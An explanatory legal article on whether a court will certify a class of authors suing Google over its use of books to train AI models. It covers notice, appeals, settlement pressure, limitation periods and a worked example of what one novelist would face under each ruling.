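If the court certified only the Pirated Books Subclass, many authors would not know whether the class still protected them or whether they needed to sue, because an author can't tell from outside whether Google's copy of a novel came from a pirate site or a publisher.

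Members of an injunction class would not normally lose their claims for money, because the Ninth Circuit held in *Hiser v. Franklin* (1996) that a class suit seeking only an injunction generally does not bar later damages suits over the same events. But if Google won the injunction case because the court found its training was fair use, it could try to hold members to that finding when they sued for damages.

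The judge could certify an issues class under Rule 23(c)(4) to decide whether Google copied books for training, and leave ownership and damages for later. *Valentino*, which Google cites against a class, helps the plaintiffs here because the Ninth Circuit said a judge may separate out common issues even when they do not predominate in the case as a whole. Class members would still need a second round of proceedings to collect any money, so the judge would have to be satisfied that the first round was worth holding.

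The evidence is mixed on whether Judge Lee would allow a second attempt. When she struck the fail-safe class in April 2025, she suggested a replacement. By August she was much less patient, complaining in a scheduling order that the parties had "helped themselves to more judicial resources than necessary" and had filed six briefs about a single extension. She might let the plaintiffs correct a few words of a definition, but she seems unlikely to allow another long search through Google's data.

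### Notice and opting out

Members of a damages class must receive the best notice practicable, including individual notice to everyone the parties can identify with reasonable effort. The notice must cover the claims, who belongs to the class, how and by what date members can opt out, and the fact that the judgment will bind everyone who does not opt out.

The plaintiffs normally pay for notifying the class. In *Eisen v. Carlisle & Jacquelin* (1974), the Supreme Court required a man with a $70 claim to pay for individual notice to about 2.25 million people, at a cost of roughly $225,000. Email has made notice cheaper, but someone still has to find the class members' addresses first.

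The names might come from the defendant, as in the Anthropic case. Mondaq's *Judge certifies authors copyright class action against Anthropic* reported that Anthropic had until 1 August 2025, about two weeks after certification, to give the plaintiffs' lawyers the titles, authors, publishers and book numbers for the books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Google says it has no comparable list, so notice would probably take much longer to prepare.

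Courts usually notify class members before deciding who is right, because otherwise members could wait for the result and leave if the class lost. Members of an injunction class cannot leave, and the judge can decide whether to notify them.

### Asking for an immediate appeal

Neither side can appeal a certification ruling immediately as of right. Rule 23(f) gives the loser 14 days to ask the Ninth Circuit for permission. In *Chamberlan v. Ford* (2005), that court said it would usually agree only in one of these situations:

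- The ruling is questionable and would effectively end the case for one side regardless of the merits, because the plaintiffs' own claims are too small to pursue or the defendant would have to settle.
- The ruling raises an unsettled and fundamental question about class actions that is likely to escape review later.
- The ruling is plainly wrong.

Either side could make a reasonable argument under the first two. Few authors could afford to continue the case alone, Google could face billions of dollars in damages, and no appeals court has yet reviewed a contested class in an AI training case.

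A request to appeal does not automatically pause the case, but the judge may pause it. In a suit by Team Schierl Companies against the Wisconsin hospital group Aspirus, the judge refused to certify a class, then paused the case while the plaintiffs asked to appeal. After the appeals court turned down their request, the judge restarted the case in the *Order on Motion for Stay* (2026) and noted that refusing the class had "simplified" it.

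If the Ninth Circuit refused to hear an appeal from the authors and artists now, they could challenge Judge Lee's ruling only after finishing their own cases. They could not speed this up by dropping their claims, a tactic the Supreme Court rejected in *Microsoft v. Baker* (2017).

### The pressure to settle

Certification puts pressure on a defendant to settle because it multiplies the cost of losing. Suppose Google thought it had a 10 per cent chance of losing at trial and paying $30,000 per work, the maximum without wilfulness. Its expected loss would be $69,000 for the 23 works listed for the eight plaintiffs, but $1.5 billion for a class with 500,000 works. Anthropic settled for coincidentally the same amount, $1.5 billion, within six weeks of a class being certified against it.

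Google is better able to wait, and it has fought certified classes through to a verdict before. Law360's *Judge Denies Google Users' Bid For $2.36B, Won't Decertify Data-Gathering Classes* (2026) reported on a privacy case in which a jury awarded $425 million to two classes of mobile device users. The judge then refused both to order Google to give up another $2.36 billion in profits and to decertify the classes.

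Certification would also have one advantage for Google, because a fair use win against the eight plaintiffs alone would leave all the other copyright owners free to sue.

### What the eight could do alone

If the court refuses to certify the class, the eight plaintiffs could still pursue their own claims. Chrome users chose to do this in *Calhoun* after they were denied class certification, and a judge largely denied Google's request to dismiss several of their claims, according to Law360's *Google Can't Ditch Most Chrome Privacy Claims*.

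The eight plaintiffs could recover $17,250 for their 23 listed works at the usual statutory minimum of $750 each, or $690,000 at $30,000 each. Either sum would be small compared with the cost of litigating against Google through trial. Section 505 of the Copyright Act lets a judge order the loser to pay the winner's legal fees, which could make the case worth pursuing for the plaintiffs' lawyers. But if Google won, the plaintiffs could have to pay its fees.

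Without a certified class, Google could also settle privately with the eight plaintiffs and owe nothing to anyone else. A judge has to approve a settlement that binds a certified class.

If the eight won at trial, other authors might benefit. Under *Parklane Hosiery v. Shore* (1979), a judge may stop a defendant from disputing an issue that it has already fully litigated and lost. Another novelist could therefore argue that Google was bound by a finding that its training was not fair use. Judges can refuse to apply this rule, and Google would argue that fair use depends on the book.

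### The three-year limit

Section 507(b) of the Copyright Act gives owners three years to sue after a claim "accrued". In the Ninth Circuit, that generally means three years after the owner discovered the infringement or reasonably should have. The Supreme Court has never decided whether this is correct, so Google could ask a higher court to count from the day of copying.

Each act of infringement has its own three-year period for suing, as the Supreme Court explained in *Petrella v. Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer* (2014). If Google copied a novel again for a new Gemini model, the author could sue over that copy even if the time to sue over the copy made for LaMDA had run out.

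A pending class action pauses the time limit for people in the proposed class to file their own suits. The Supreme Court adopted this rule in *American Pipe v. Utah* (1974) because otherwise every member would have to file a suit in case the judge refused the class. After a refusal, the time limit resumes, and members can sue individually in the time they have left. Several appeals courts have held that it resumes on the day of the trial judge's ruling, even if the plaintiffs appeal.

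The pause does not help anyone bring another class action. In *China Agritech v. Resh* (2018), investors filed a third class action after judges had refused to certify the first two. The Supreme Court held that the third came too late, since lawyers could otherwise keep proposing classes indefinitely.

*China Agritech* probably explains the timing of the publishers' New York suit. They filed on Friday 10 July 2026, the last working day before the third anniversary of the first complaint against Google. If they had waited for Judge Lee to rule, Google could have argued that the 2023 complaint put every publisher on notice and that a new class action was too late.

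The textbook authors face the same difficulty because they came forward that September. PayAuthors reported that the lead lawyers were willing to accept a separate complaint. That may help less than it seems if the complaint proposes a class, since Google could say the time to propose one expired in July.

The time limit for suing may have started running again in October 2025 for owners of unregistered works, music, video and software, because that month's motion left those works out of the proposed class. Changes to the class definition make it hard to say exactly whose time limit was paused, and when. That uncertainty may help owners, because in *DeFries v. Union Pacific* (2024) the Ninth Circuit resolved doubts about a narrowed class definition in favour of keeping the time limit paused.

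Owners of one or two works that Google copied years ago are the most likely to end up without a usable claim. If the court refuses to certify the class, they may still have a right to sue for some time, but they would have no affordable way to do it and could not join a new class.

### What remains of the timetable

Summary judgment motions were due on 8 July 2026, ahead of the last hearing date of 11 September. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Lee stays Concord Music v. Anthropic I 90 days* (2026) listed the July deadline as stayed until the judge decides the outstanding motions, including the one for class certification. No replacement dates have appeared, and there has been no report of an order formally cancelling the trial date of 19 January 2027.

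The only upcoming hearing with a known date is the 6 January hearing on the textbook authors' request. The August 2025 schedule left about a year between the certification hearing and the trial. If Judge Lee ruled in January 2027 and allowed a similar interval, the trial would start in early 2028, or later if the Ninth Circuit agreed to hear an appeal.

Another case before Judge Lee could show how she approaches fair use in AI training before she has to decide the question for Google. In *Concord Music v. Anthropic*, music publishers are suing over song lyrics. She moved the summary judgment hearing from July to 21 October 2026, and in April the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World estimated that a decision might follow around 21 December.

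Sarah Andersen is also suing Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. Judge William Orrick, of the same district, is due to consider summary judgment and class certification in that case on 17 February 2027. If Judge Lee hasn't ruled by then, Judge Orrick's decision could be the first on a class of image owners in an AI training case.

### One novelist, two rulings

Suppose a novelist published a book with an ISBN in March 2020 and registered it that April. The publisher pays her royalties. Google first trained on the book on 1 June 2021, without permission, and Judge Lee rules on 1 March 2027.

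If the judge certifies the Books Class for damages:

1. Google has until 15 March to ask for an immediate appeal. If the case continues, the lawyers compile a list of works and match the novel to its registration.
2. The novelist receives a notice. She can leave by the deadline and sue alone, or do nothing and stay in without paying a lawyer.
3. If Google wins at trial, she loses her claim over the copying the case covered. If the class wins, Google owes one award for her book, and she has to show that she is entitled to a share.
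4. Suppose the award is $750, the lawyers receive a quarter and she splits the rest equally with her publisher. She gets about $281. With an award of $3,000, she gets $1,125.

If the judge refuses to certify any class:

1. The novelist's clock starts again on 1 March 2027. She may not receive a notice telling her so.
2. If her three years began on the day of copying, she had used all but 326 days when the first complaint paused the clock on 11 July 2023. She must sue by 21 January 2028. She has longer if a court counts from when she should have discovered the copying.
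3. She needs enough evidence to allege plausibly that Google used her book, and she has to find it without access to Google's training data.
4. She can sue in federal court, where the ordinary maximum for her book is $30,000. Or she can try the Copyright Claims Board, a small claims tribunal at the Copyright Office that can award up to $15,000 for a work registered in time. Google can opt out of the Board's process, which would leave her with the federal court or nothing.

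The deadline in the second list applies only if the first complaint covered the novelist. If Google persuaded a court that the pause in the time limit began only with the consolidated complaint of December 2024, and that her three years ran from the day of copying, her claim would have expired in June 2024. A novelist who might want to sue alone would therefore be safer seeing a lawyer before Judge Lee rules.
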